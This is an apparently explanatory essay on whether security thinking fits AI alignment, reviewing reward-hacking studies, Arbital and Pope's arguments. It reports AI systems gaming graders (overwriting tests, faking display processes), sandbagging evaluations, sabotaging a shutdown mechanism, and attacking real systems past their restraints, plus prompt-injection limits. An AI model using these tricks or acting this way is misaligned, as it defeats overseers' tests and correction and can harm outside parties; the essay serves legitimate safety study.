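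Schneier reached a similar conclusion with Barath Raghavan in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (January 2026). They argue that developers can block particular attacks but not all of them. They point out that a drive-through worker wouldn't hand over the cash in the till just because a customer asked for it while ordering, since she knows what her job is and what customers normally ask for. They think today's models lack that sense of context.

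The success of Constitutional Classifiers is compatible with these judgements. AISI observes that a filter is easier to build where a dangerous subject has few harmless uses. Few people need detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, so Anthropic can block those instructions while inconveniencing almost nobody. Ordinary emails, however, are full of instructions, and an AI agent that refused to read them would be useless.

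Limiting the damage an agent can do also makes it less useful. An assistant that can draft emails but not send them is safer, but its owner has to send each one. Rescorla accepts that each new tool makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous, and doubts that this trade-off will go away soon. His advice also applies when there is no attacker. His examples of cases where nobody meant any harm include an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on AI safety.

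## What happens when the optimiser is the AI itself?

Nobody attacked the agent that tried to delete a Meta employee's messages. An AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan may find a harmful one without an outsider's help, and its developers will naturally forbid that plan. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* predicts that the AI will then often switch to the most similar plan the prohibition doesn't cover.

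### Happiness without heroin

In Arbital's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It starts well, organising files, telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. The programmers make it more capable, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from its score for doing so.

After the next improvement, the AI plans to use cocaine. The programmers ban the drugs on the official schedule, so it plans research into a drug that isn't listed. They ban it from forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone. It then plans to build a separate machine to force drugs on people. Later it plans to pay people to do this, and finally to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. When the programmers ban that too, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. The problem seems fixed until the AI has become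 too capable for them to change its goal. Then it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Arbital writes the AI's goal in round i as U_i, and the best plan available under that goal as X_i. The programmers dislike X_i, so they write a penalty P_i, which is negative for the plans it covers and zero for all others. The new goal is

U_(i+1) = U_i + P_i.

After the programmers penalise a bad plan, the AI's best remaining plan is acceptable for a while. Then the AI becomes able to consider more options, and its new best plan is almost the same as the penalised one but differs just enough to escape the penalty. Each patch therefore produces a period of good behaviour, which the programmers may mistake for a permanent fix.

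A small invented example shows how many patches they need. Suppose the AI knows of four plans.

| Plan | Score under the AI's goal | Value to the programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −100 |
| Give people cocaine | 90 | −100 |
| Tell jokes and take out the garbage | 60 | 60 |
| Keep people mildly sedated | 40 | −50 |

The AI chooses heroin. A penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −5, so the AI chooses cocaine instead. The same penalty on cocaine makes jokes and garbage the highest-scoring plan. Sedation needs no ban because the AI already prefers jokes and garbage to it. The programmers need two bans because two bad plans score above the intended one. If the AI later learns of fifty more drugs that score above 60, they need fifty more bans, or one ban broad enough to cover them all. A broad ban is less work, but in Arbital's story the AI then finds plans just outside the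 banned category.

The penalty also has to be large enough. Subtracting ten points would leave heroin at 85, still well above the jokes. A penalty that works today may fail once the AI becomes more capable. If it could give heroin to a whole city at once and score 9,500, losing 100 points would not change its choice.

### Why tic-tac-toe is safe

Arbital expects this pattern under three conditions:

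- The AI chooses plans by their results, so whatever made the forbidden plan attractive also favours plans like it.
- There are so many possible plans that nobody can be sure of having described everything close to the forbidden one.
- The designers can't state exactly what they want.

Tic-tac-toe has too few possibilities for the pattern to arise. Suppose a program's designers penalise it for playing in the centre. The game has fewer than 6,000 positions, so they can check them all and confirm that no other square plays almost the same role.

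Nobody can check every chess position, but a chess program's designers can say exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need a growing list of bad moves. But if a poor program kept making bad queen moves to the right edge of the board, a rule against them might lead it to move the queen to the left edge instead, because the rule wouldn't correct the faulty judgement behind the moves.

Companies sometimes behave this way when a new law forbids a profitable practice, switching to another practice that barely complies. Arbital warns that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, but says such cases show that the argument can hold in practice.

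### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, an early program written by Douglas Lenat at Stanford, went through a round of rule changes in a real competition. It tried variations on ideas and kept rules of thumb that seemed to work. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes using it to design fleets for a tournament of the war game Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits under more than a hundred pages of rules.

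The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships would be best, and most entrants brought similar fleets. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. It also included a tiny ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. The fleet won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

Rule changes then cancelled most of the fleet's unusual features. But they created different loopholes, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

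Eurisko had used warships as fuel tenders, support ships that have to stay away from the battle, so that a damaged ship at the front could trade places with a fresh one at the rear. One of the tournament directors' rule changes made this exchange slower. The revised rules allowed another trick, in which a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Both tricks kept damaged ships from weakening the fleet, but the second was hardly a close variant of the first.

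Eurisko also had a lot of help from Lenat, who looked through its results about every 12 hours of running time and removed rules he thought were bad. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win. The story is good evidence that a search can find new loopholes after someone closes the old ones, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do unaided or how closely the new loopholes would resemble the old.

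### Closing exploits during training

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. **Reward hacking** means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward measures the wrong thing, so designers have to change what they reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable but a bug lets the AI skip the task, so designers have to repair the training environment, the simulated setting where the AI practises.

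*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during a single training run, even though the developers had audited the environments beforehand. One environment exposed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct answer in a project's saved history. Some of the fixes repaired broken tasks rather than preventing cheating, and we can't tell from the total how often one repair led to another exploit.

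In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tracked individual repairs. They first had AI agents try to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks, and found that 409 were exploitable, often in several ways. One task required a virtual display that supported three screen sizes. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a fake display process, or replacing the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answer. Blocking any one of these methods would have left the other two available.

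The researchers then had one AI, the attacker, attack the graders (the programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task) and another, the fixer, repair them, for up to 15 rounds. One task required a repair to Astropy, an astronomy library. The attacker replaced the grader's tests with its own, so the fixer stopped accepting test files. The attacker then disabled a comparison function that the new tests imported from another library. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, and the attacker overwrote it. The fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests, after which the attacker made up answers for the cases tested, skipped tests and ended the program early.

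This is close to the sequence Arbital describes, but here the repairs eventually worked. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made the repairs, failed in all three attempts to cheat on the final version. All three attempts succeeded against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, after studying a collection of attacks.

The table gives results for 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a widely used set of tests for AI agents. The percentages are shares of Opus 5's attempts. In the first repair, the researchers isolated the grader by running it separately and giving it only the files the agent was supposed to produce.

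| State of the graders | Cheated without hints | Cheated using published exploits | Cheated after reading the grader's code | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

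Isolating the grader accounted for most of the improvement against published exploits, but almost none against an attacker who could read the code. Repeated repairs mattered more against that attacker, but they did far more with isolation than without it. When Zeng and colleagues ran the repairs without isolation, Opus 5 still cheated in 92.8% of attempts after reading the code.

The experiment also gives some hope that a model's defences can still work once stronger models arrive, because a weaker model's repairs reduced cheating by stronger ones. Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could cheat on 295 tasks without hints before the repairs. After the repairs, all three of its attempts to cheat failed on 201 of these tasks. Three failures are weak evidence that any single task is secure, since an attack that works 60% of the time would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

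Zeng and colleagues told their attackers to cheat, whereas Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to score well under simulated rules for subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents. The model read the rules and the scoring method and wrote a plan, which another AI scored. Whenever a plan succeeded by exploiting a loophole, the researchers' software wrote a patch and added it to the rules. Any later plan that violated a patch earned nothing.

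In 32 settings based on real regulations, the researchers removed amendments that had closed past loopholes. The trained model rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of those amendments. Without training, but given a growing list of patches, the same model found loopholes matching 43%. The model may have read about some of the loopholes before the experiment, but that applies equally to both results. In two sets of invented rules, training gave no clear advantage over the best of the simpler search methods.

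In the airline setting, one plan was for travellers to look for "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger buys a cheap ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. They would carry only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final destination, and avoid linking their frequent flyer accounts to these bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten amendments.

Liu and colleagues ran five settings for 100 rounds instead of the usual ten. Scores generally peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes to the end. Later plans often scored lower and reused an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the patches. We would expect this if each ban removed the best remaining exploit and left slightly worse ones. Many patches were also poor because they addressed an exploit's visible wording rather than how it worked.

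Making existing penalties up to twenty times larger mostly delayed the first loophole. This is unsurprising, since raising a penalty doesn't make a plan that avoids it less attractive.

None of these studies directly tests Arbital's prediction. A direct test would ban a trained AI's preferred exploit, make the AI more capable, and measure how closely its next exploit resembled the banned one. Zeng and colleagues tested stronger attackers but prompted them to cheat, while Liu and colleagues relied on an AI-run simulation and described the resemblance without measuring it. The studies do show that closing one exploit often leads a search to another, but not that this continues indefinitely.

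*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used an AI agent to look for weaknesses in its training environments, fixed those the agent found, and repeated the search until it found none. *StoreBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents run a shop, distinguishes "no current model exploits this" from "no optimizer can profit from this". MiMo's search supports something close to the first claim, for one agent. StoreBench's own exploiting program now scores 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest strategies, but it replays known exploits, so its low score can't rule out new ones.

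### Would anyone build such an AI?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Arbital's argument on the same page. He agreed with most of it but doubted that anyone would build an AI to maximise an explicit goal and then exclude bad solutions with improvised penalties, because that approach looked "totally doomed". He expected reasonable people to work on designs that were workable, or at least unworkable for subtler reasons. He argued that if designers can't define what they want, they will have to build something that doesn't maximise an explicit definition.

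Christiano had proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about what advanced AIs would be like. He expected them to end up choosing the best option from a very large range, and he thought this would eventually apply to approval-directed agents too.

Developers' later work only partly supports Christiano. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes rules that block cheating during training, which its developers wrote after observing how models cheated. Apparently sensible people were therefore patching a search for a high score. But they also removed leaked solutions beforehand and excluded confirmed cheating from the training data. The rules limit what the model can do in a training environment and aren't meant to fully specify the goals it should have after release, so Christiano may still be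 right about how developers will specify those goals.

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested having the AI learn from its patches. Suppose a cleaning robot rushes and breaks a white vase. Its owner patches this by forbidding it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. After several such patches, the robot could infer from what they have in common that it shouldn't break any vases. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

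This would help most where the intended rule is the simplest one that fits the examples. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be simpler than anything the person meant. Arbital also says that a set of examples probably couldn't capture everything people care about.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model's later plans followed the wording of the patches but kept the same trick. These plans don't test Armstrong's proposal, because the training rewarded the model for complying with each patch and scoring well, but not for working out what the patches were for.

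### Not running the search

The AI equivalent of hashing the passwords would be to stop assuming that a search won't find a harmful plan. In the dialogue on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky argues that nobody should run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail. A designer who never runs such a search doesn't have to anticipate and block each harmful result it could produce.

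Arbital illustrates the danger with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's creators would control the signal and use it to train the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would then be working as designed, since its only aim is reward. If its creators guarded the signal, AIXI would look for a way around their protections.

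To detect such designs, Arbital proposes the **Omni Test**, which checks whether the AI would hurt us, or want to defeat its other safety measures, if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, the design is wrong, even if the AI is far too weak to do any harm today. Arbital compares this to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up. NASA's engineers would fix the software without first working out whether the planets will ever line up.

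The test applies to the AI's aims, so an AI can fail it even if it is too weak to do harm. Nobody can carry out the test on a real system, so a designer has to work out what the AI would do with unlimited power. This is hard when the AI's aims come from training and not from a written formula. She can also use the test to reject a design, but not to find out how to build a better one.

One way to avoid a harmful search is to restrict what the AI searches. A chess program considers only legal moves, so a million times more computing power makes it better at chess without leading it to consider bribing its opponent. Arbital recommends limiting the search like this, or building an AI that aims at the right thing, rather than letting a harmful search run and trying to stop it from succeeding.

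For a more general AI, Yudkowsky recommends an **allowlist**, which permits only the listed methods, rather than a **blocklist**, which forbids only the listed methods. If the happiness programmers had allowed only jokes and garbage, they would have had one plan to check, and the discovery of fifty new drugs would have made no difference. The AI might still discover a new method, but an operator would have to approve it before the AI could use it, so the operator would no longer need to notice a dangerous plan and press a stop button in time.

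An allowlist makes an AI less useful, because it rules out good new ideas until somebody has examined them. It also protects people only if the permitted actions are safe in combination, and Liu and colleagues point out that an agent's plan can become harmful when it combines several permitted actions. For example, each step in the hidden-city trick is something an ordinary passenger might do. The operator may therefore have to approve whole plans, which takes longer and requires her to understand them.

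### Measuring improvement instead of guessing its speed

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. He once suggested measuring the improvement so that the system wouldn't do too much thinking unsupervised if it had a breakthrough overnight. His listener thought such rapid progress was unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, and that if the AI improves by more than a set amount, it should stop until a programmer has checked what happened.

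Suppose the limit is 10%. An AI that improves by 1% a day would stop after about ten days, and one that could double its ability in a second would stop within that second. The designer doesn't need to know how fast the AI improves, as long as the system checks each improvement before using it. If it checked only once an hour, the faster AI could run for most of an hour at twice its former ability.

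This design assumes that tests can measure a model's abilities accurately, instead of assuming how fast a breakthrough would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its dangerous abilities. A model that understated them could exceed the 10% limit without triggering the pause. The new assumption is still an improvement, because researchers can test a measuring method in advance but can't observe the speed of a breakthrough before it happens.

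### Agents that want a good grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that the structure of some designs creates a harmful search. In these designs, one part of the AI proposes plans and aims to get a high grade for them from another part. Any wide search against an imperfect grader tends to find the grader's mistakes, but here the part proposing plans also has a reason to look for them, because a plan that fools the grader serves its aim as well as a plan that deserves the grade.

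Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about his mother judging that he works hard. They behave alike until the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that she unconsciously judges her son more favourably when he spends time near that teacher. He starts studying a little less and visiting the gym more. The better he understands his mother, the more mistakes in her judgement he can exploit, while the first child has no use for them.

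On this view, a simple goal isn't enough to make the AI safe, because an AI that wanted high marks for making diamonds, or for moving one strawberry, would still look for plans that fooled the grader. Arbital puts more weight on how complicated human values are, but Turner's examples suggest that simplifying the task won't help much if the AI is trying to get high marks rather than to do the task.

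Developers might try to make the grader more capable as the AI improves, reasoning that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Turner doubts that judging is still easier when the AI uses knowledge of how the grader works to design a plan that misleads it. He would prefer to use the grader during training to teach the AI to care about diamonds, rather than build an AI that pursues a high grade. The AI and the grader would then no longer work against each other.

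His argument is strongest for an AI whose main or only aim is the grade. A person who picks the best of three projects may overrate one because she was in a bad mood when she considered the others, but she has hardly searched for ways to fool herself. Training with a grader also doesn't necessarily produce an AI that wants good grades, and whether it does matters a great deal for the comparison with computer security. There is some evidence that such training encourages cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found that reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more reward hacking.

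### Proofs about what an AI will do

Some researchers want to prove that an AI's actions are safe, as engineers already prove that certain software libraries can't crash. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general version of this idea in 2024. Their approach needs a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check that the AI's actions meet the specification.

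*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several ways to pursue such guarantees. One is to have an AI turn part of what it has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. This won't work for everything the AI has learned, just as a physicist can write a program that steers a rocket but can't write down how she recognises her mother. Another way is to build large systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. The report also recommends research on world models, which it says "remain challenging to construct".

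That difficulty leads to the main objection, which is that a proof of this kind shows only that the AI's actions are safe if the world behaves like the model and the specification rules out everything harmful. The verifier can confirm that the conclusion follows from these conditions, but not that the conditions hold. In Arbital's happiness example, the programmers might prove that no plan ever causes anyone to receive a drug. The proof would be correct, but the AI could still alter people's brains to produce opiates, because that wouldn't involve anyone receiving a drug.

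Errors in the world model may be even harder to notice. If the AI picks the highest-scoring plan that the verifier accepts, it will tend to favour plans whose value or safety the model overestimates. A few errors that hardly matter for ordinary plans could then determine which plan it chooses. The defenders' best reply is that a written model gives other people something definite to criticise, as Coral's list of neutral claims did for the password system. The defenders can also keep the model's claims narrow enough to check.

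*Containment Verification* (2026) takes this narrower approach by proving limits on the actions an AI agent can take through a controlled boundary, without proving anything about the AI's aims. The guarantee therefore holds even if the AI is badly misaligned, provided every external effect passes through the boundary. The proof does not cover network access that bypasses the boundary, operating system flaws or hardware faults. It also applies to a formal model of the program, not the Python code that runs.

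The paper describes another way for a proof to succeed without protecting anything. Suppose a specification says that the agent encrypts every file it sends to a stranger. If the formal model contains no way to send files, the statement is true because it never applies, and the verifier accepts it even though the real agent might still send files unencrypted. The paper proposes also checking that each safety condition covers at least one situation that can arise.

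Verifiers also have a mathematical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed, finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has, because some compliant cases are too complex for it. A designer can still use such a verifier by allowing only the actions it certifies. Like an allowlist, this blocks some safe actions but doesn't require her to recognise every danger.

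The boundary in *Containment Verification* can't check whether what the AI writes is true or manipulative, because that depends on what the words mean. If the AI is allowed to send messages to its operator, a message that misleads her into approving a harmful plan can pass through the boundary without violating any property the designers proved.

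## Does the comparison with computer security hold for training AI?

An AI that deliberately misled its operator would be an adversary, and the lessons of computer security would apply to it directly. It is less obvious that they apply to training an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 5%, argued in March 2023 that they mostly don't. He was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky said AI would almost certainly end humanity.

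### Pope's objections

Pope reads the security mindset as a claim that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to how hard alignment will be and which research is worth doing. He doubts this because most fields aren't like computer security, and he thinks machine learning is especially unlike it.

Language models can tolerate the sort of change that may ruin a password system. An engineer can swap two neighbouring layers of a trained model (two of the stages that process the text in turn), and the model will work almost as well as before. She can train copies of a model on different tasks, then add together the changes in their weights to get one model that does several of the tasks. She can join parts of two models without retraining either. If she doubles a model's size and changes nothing else, it usually learns faster. Pope's example of a harmful change to a password system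 is adding the salt after hashing the password instead of before. An attacker can strip that salt off, so it gives almost no protection.

This is good evidence that trained networks tolerate careless internal changes. It is weaker evidence that they withstand a deliberate search for ways to make them fail, because the same kind of network mislabels pictures after image changes too small for people to see.

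Pope mainly argues that training has no adversary searching for flaws in the training method. He accepts that users attack AI systems, but says the model isn't trying to jailbreak itself. If a filter blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers will switch to the ones that work, and the filter will soon block almost none. Pope expects a training method that produces good values 99% of the time to stay that reliable, because gradient descent, the standard procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, doesn't adapt to defeat the method.

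Pope also argues that an AI can be aligned without being impossible to corrupt. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make even a very moral person act badly, but nobody concludes that all people have bad values. He thinks it matters more whether someone seeks out such conditions or avoids them. People try to avoid torture, and an AI that knew it could be fooled and didn't want to be would also take precautions. He thinks such an AI would be far easier to build than one that nobody can fool. His evidence for this was thin, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 expressed disapproval of attempts to corrupt them only in conversation and after he had adjusted his prompts.

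### 99% of what?

The argument from 99% depends on what the percentage counts. Suppose it counts training runs, so that one run in a hundred produces an AI with bad values. If companies train 100 such AIs, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one is bad is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

This requires only repetition, not an adversary. Pope's answer is to repeat the training on purpose and look for inputs on which the resulting models disagree. But the runs would probably share their data and method, so a common-cause failure could spoil all the models, and they might then not disagree about anything.

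Now suppose that the 99% refers to situations, and that a single AI behaves well in all but 1% of them. If it has a million conversations a day, it will behave badly 10,000 times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the failures are, which the percentage doesn't measure. Most might be rude replies. A company could also measure the failures and lower the rate by fixing the most common ones, as engineers do with cars.

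In *Coverage-driven alignment* (2026), Yoav Hollander, an engineer who has spent decades testing chips and self-driving cars, recommends doing this systematically. He would divide situations by features such as the AI's role and what tempts it to misbehave, then record how much testing each combination has had and how often the AI failed. In his invented example, testers have done only 23% of the planned tests on an AI chief executive tempted by profit, a gap that a single figure of 99% would hide.

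Hollander warns that the method helps less with security, because a failure rate loses its meaning once an adversary can deliberately cause the worst case. He treats an already misaligned model as a security problem. But he thinks training a mostly well-behaved model to behave well in unusual cases is much more like road safety, a view close to Pope's.

The trained AI may also do the searching. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each, and carries out the one it rates highest. If its mistakes are unrelated to its ratings, the chosen plan has a 1% chance of being a mistake. If every misjudged plan looks better than every sound one, the agent will choose a misjudged plan unless it misjudges none, so the probability of a mistake is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. Pope's 99% is therefore safe only if the AI's errors don't tend to make plans look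 attractive. Turner's two children differ in this respect, since only the one who wants his mother's good opinion gains from her mistakes.

### A system that thinks back

Matthew Gray, one of Pope's readers, thought that Pope had missed the reason for the comparison. Gray distinguished security from ordinary software engineering by whether the system is "thinking back". He found it strange to say that only malicious users bring intelligence to the problem, when the goal is to build an intelligent system.

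Pope replied that the laws governing training don't reason about how to defeat the developer. He said a misaligned AI would, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate, but that the task is to avoid creating such an AI. Gray agreed about the laws but pointed out that a developer also has to choose what to reward and which data to train on, and he believes most choices would produce a misaligned AI. On his view, the developer should therefore ask what kind of AI each choice would create, and what that AI would do, before training it.

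So they disagree about how many of the available choices lead to an acceptable AI. Pope thinks many do, partly because large models are good at working out what their examples were meant to teach. He cites an experiment in which versions of the language model RoBERTa with little general training learned superficial shortcuts from a set of examples, while versions with more training learned the intended grammatical rule. Armstrong's cleaning robot needs the same ability to generalise from white vases to vases of any colour. Gray was unsure that this would carry over to new abilities. He doubted that methods for keeping a chatbot polite would stop an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients.

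Pope and Gray also disagreed about whether the security mindset applies to raising children. Pope joked that nobody would want a parenting book based on it. Gray, who lived with three small children, mentioned childproofing and then a better example, a teaching method called Direct Instruction. Its designers have to imagine the wrong rules pupils might infer, then choose examples that leave almost no way to infer them.

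Yudkowsky's brief reply did not answer the case against the comparison. He called the post rather long, asked Pope for his strongest point, and objected that Pope had criticised an unscripted interview when a written list of Yudkowsky's arguments was available.

Arbital's entry on the safety mindset gives a better idea of Yudkowsky's position. It imagines a client asking a security professional for an operating system that nobody will hack for a century, with the fate of the world depending on it. It says the professional should ask the client not to let the world depend on that. The entry argues that the first line of defence against an AI should be that it doesn't want to hurt anyone, since people probably can't outwit something far cleverer than they are. Pope says he wants the same thing, but he thinks Yudkowsky greatly overestimates how hard it is to achieve.

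In 2026 Anthropic published evidence that bears on Pope's hope that a decent AI will steer away from whatever would make it behave badly. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers reran the episode with stronger evidence, the model put the chance of real harm higher but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

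Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The goal of finishing the task seems to have biased the model's judgement. A model with the preferences Pope describes would have stopped because of its doubts.

The results for the other models were more mixed. An unreleased research model abandoned its attack after realising that the target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Because the models had been told to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, the results don't show how Claude behaves for ordinary users, though they do show that an AI can reason its way past a restraint with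 no outside attacker and, as far as Anthropic could tell, no aim beyond its task.

### Getting X, or getting something that wants Y

Christiano had already questioned the comparison in the comments on Arbital. He distinguished two problems that can arise when a developer trains a system to achieve a goal, X. She may get X and regret it, as the happiness programmers regretted the heroin. Or she may get an AI that pursues another goal, Y, which correlated with X during training.

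Christiano thought only one of the two problems was plainly like security: an AI achieves the goal it was given, and people regret having chosen that goal. Someone who writes down a goal should assume that a strong optimiser will find whatever scores highest, much as a cipher's designer assumes a capable codebreaker. He called that assumption intuitive and fairly easy to defend. The other problem is that training an AI for one goal may produce an AI with a different goal. Treating this problem like security requires assuming that whenever gradient descent achieves something impressive, it may have produced a malicious superintelligence, which Christiano found much more speculative. He expected most serious people to accept that an AI might end up with the wrong goal, but not that guarding against this resembles guarding against an attacker.

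Yudkowsky replied that developers should expect Y by default. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans care about many other things and need technical training even to understand what evolution was selecting for. He saw two links with security. First, an advanced AI that wants Y may pretend to want X. Second, a developer who has closed every gap she knows of between X and Y is like a designer who has fixed every known security hole. She still needs to write down why she thinks the remaining gap is small and let others attack her reasoning.

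Training AI resembles computer security because an AI may pretend to have the right goal. Wider testing should eventually reveal a wrong goal that the AI doesn't hide, but an AI that is hiding its goal will try to pass each new test without revealing it.

Pope rejects the argument from evolution. Evolution selects genes, which determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it can't directly adjust what a person learns in her lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking. In his account, people like ice cream because eating it is rewarding, and the lesson for developers is not to reward an AI for bad actions. Gray asked whether this just meant using the correct reward. Pope had already admitted that it wouldn't be easy, and the repairs to *Avalon-M1*'s training environments suggest that developers often set the wrong reward by accident.

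Christiano's other objection was about priorities. Some proposals for controlling AI were impractical because they would make it a hundred times as expensive to run, or would work only if AI developed in a way that seemed unlikely. Others had security flaws that show up only when someone imagines a strong optimiser. He was working mostly on the practical problems, and he thought researchers at MIRI were more interested in the security flaws. A method also fails if nobody will use it, so anyone who wants to put security first has to show that security flaws are the more likely cause of failure or the easier one to fix.

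Christiano proposed finding some workable methods first and then applying the security mindset to them. He guessed that the same order would have suited early cryptography, when people first needed ideas for a practical system of secure communication. The plan works only if there is time for the second step. Christiano thought the arguments for putting security first mostly relied on claims about future AI progress, especially very fast progress, that he found implausible.

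### Proof of concept

Pope also argued that computer security has a clear way to tell whether somebody has broken a scheme, and that alignment research doesn't. A codebreaker can show that a cipher is broken by reading the secret message, but whether an alignment proposal is broken can depend on a disputed assumption. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that are rewarded when people look and sound happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's plan would work, but he didn't think Yudkowsky had broken it, because the objection assumes that a trained AI tries to maximise its reward.

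The LessWrong writer lc drew a practical conclusion in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023). "POC" stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration of an attack, and "GTFO" means that anyone without one should leave. Under this rule, a hacker gets no credit for describing a flaw, however persuasively, until she has made something fail, preferably a deployed product but at least a toy program.

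lc thinks security people need the rule because their field rewards false alarms. If a predicted attack happens, everyone remembers who predicted it, and if it doesn't, everyone forgets. Frightening predictions also raise security researchers' pay. And it is easy to invent an attack that almost works, since the inventor rarely knows what the defenders have already done. Researchers then start "seeing ghosts", a chess expression for worrying about threats that aren't on the board.

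lc's post illustrates this with fingerd, a program whose memory error helped to take down much of the early internet. In the story, someone who has heard about such errors at a party warns the programmer. Neither understands the attack properly, so they agree on a defence against a version that wouldn't have worked, and the real attack succeeds years later. In a second telling, the partygoer has to produce a working attack. The internet still goes down, but the two have been discussing a real weakness. lc adds that both characters lacked the security mindset, because they should have changed the language or the compiler to rule out all memory errors.

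Readers objected that a demonstration, like any test, can't show that no other holes exist. They also argued that a planner may prefer a list of speculations, which will include some false alarms, to a list of finished attacks, which will leave out real dangers. One reader remarked that nobody should want a proof of concept for a misaligned superintelligence. Another pointed out that few people outside the big AI companies had access to models worth testing.

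Security professionals don't always wait for a demonstration either. OpenBSD's developers fix bugs without one, and Mozilla's have assumed that crashes showing signs of corrupted memory could be exploited with enough effort. They can do this because earlier attackers demonstrated the same kind of flaw thousands of times. The sensible version of the rule therefore lets people act on a suspected case without proof once they have seen that kind of failure often enough.

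Demonstrations in small systems can also mislead. Some researchers worried that training might produce "optimisation demons", self-reinforcing patterns that persist by exploiting flaws in the training process. A toy example with 16 adjustable numbers seemed to confirm this fear. When Ulisse Mini raised the number to 1,000, the results were very different, which Pope took as weak evidence that larger systems have less of the problem. Real models have billions of adjustable numbers, so neither version is conclusive.

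By lc's standard, some warnings about AI now have more support than others. Researchers have watched models cheat in training, and in 2025 a team reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 test runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The incidents Anthropic examined happened on real systems. But nobody has demonstrated an AI that hides a goal of its own for months and waits for a chance to act on it.

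### The 2025 book and its critics

The lack of such a demonstration was central to a dispute in 2025. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that present training methods give an AI preferences that its makers can't predict and wouldn't share. Their main concern is the gap between "before", when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first attempt.

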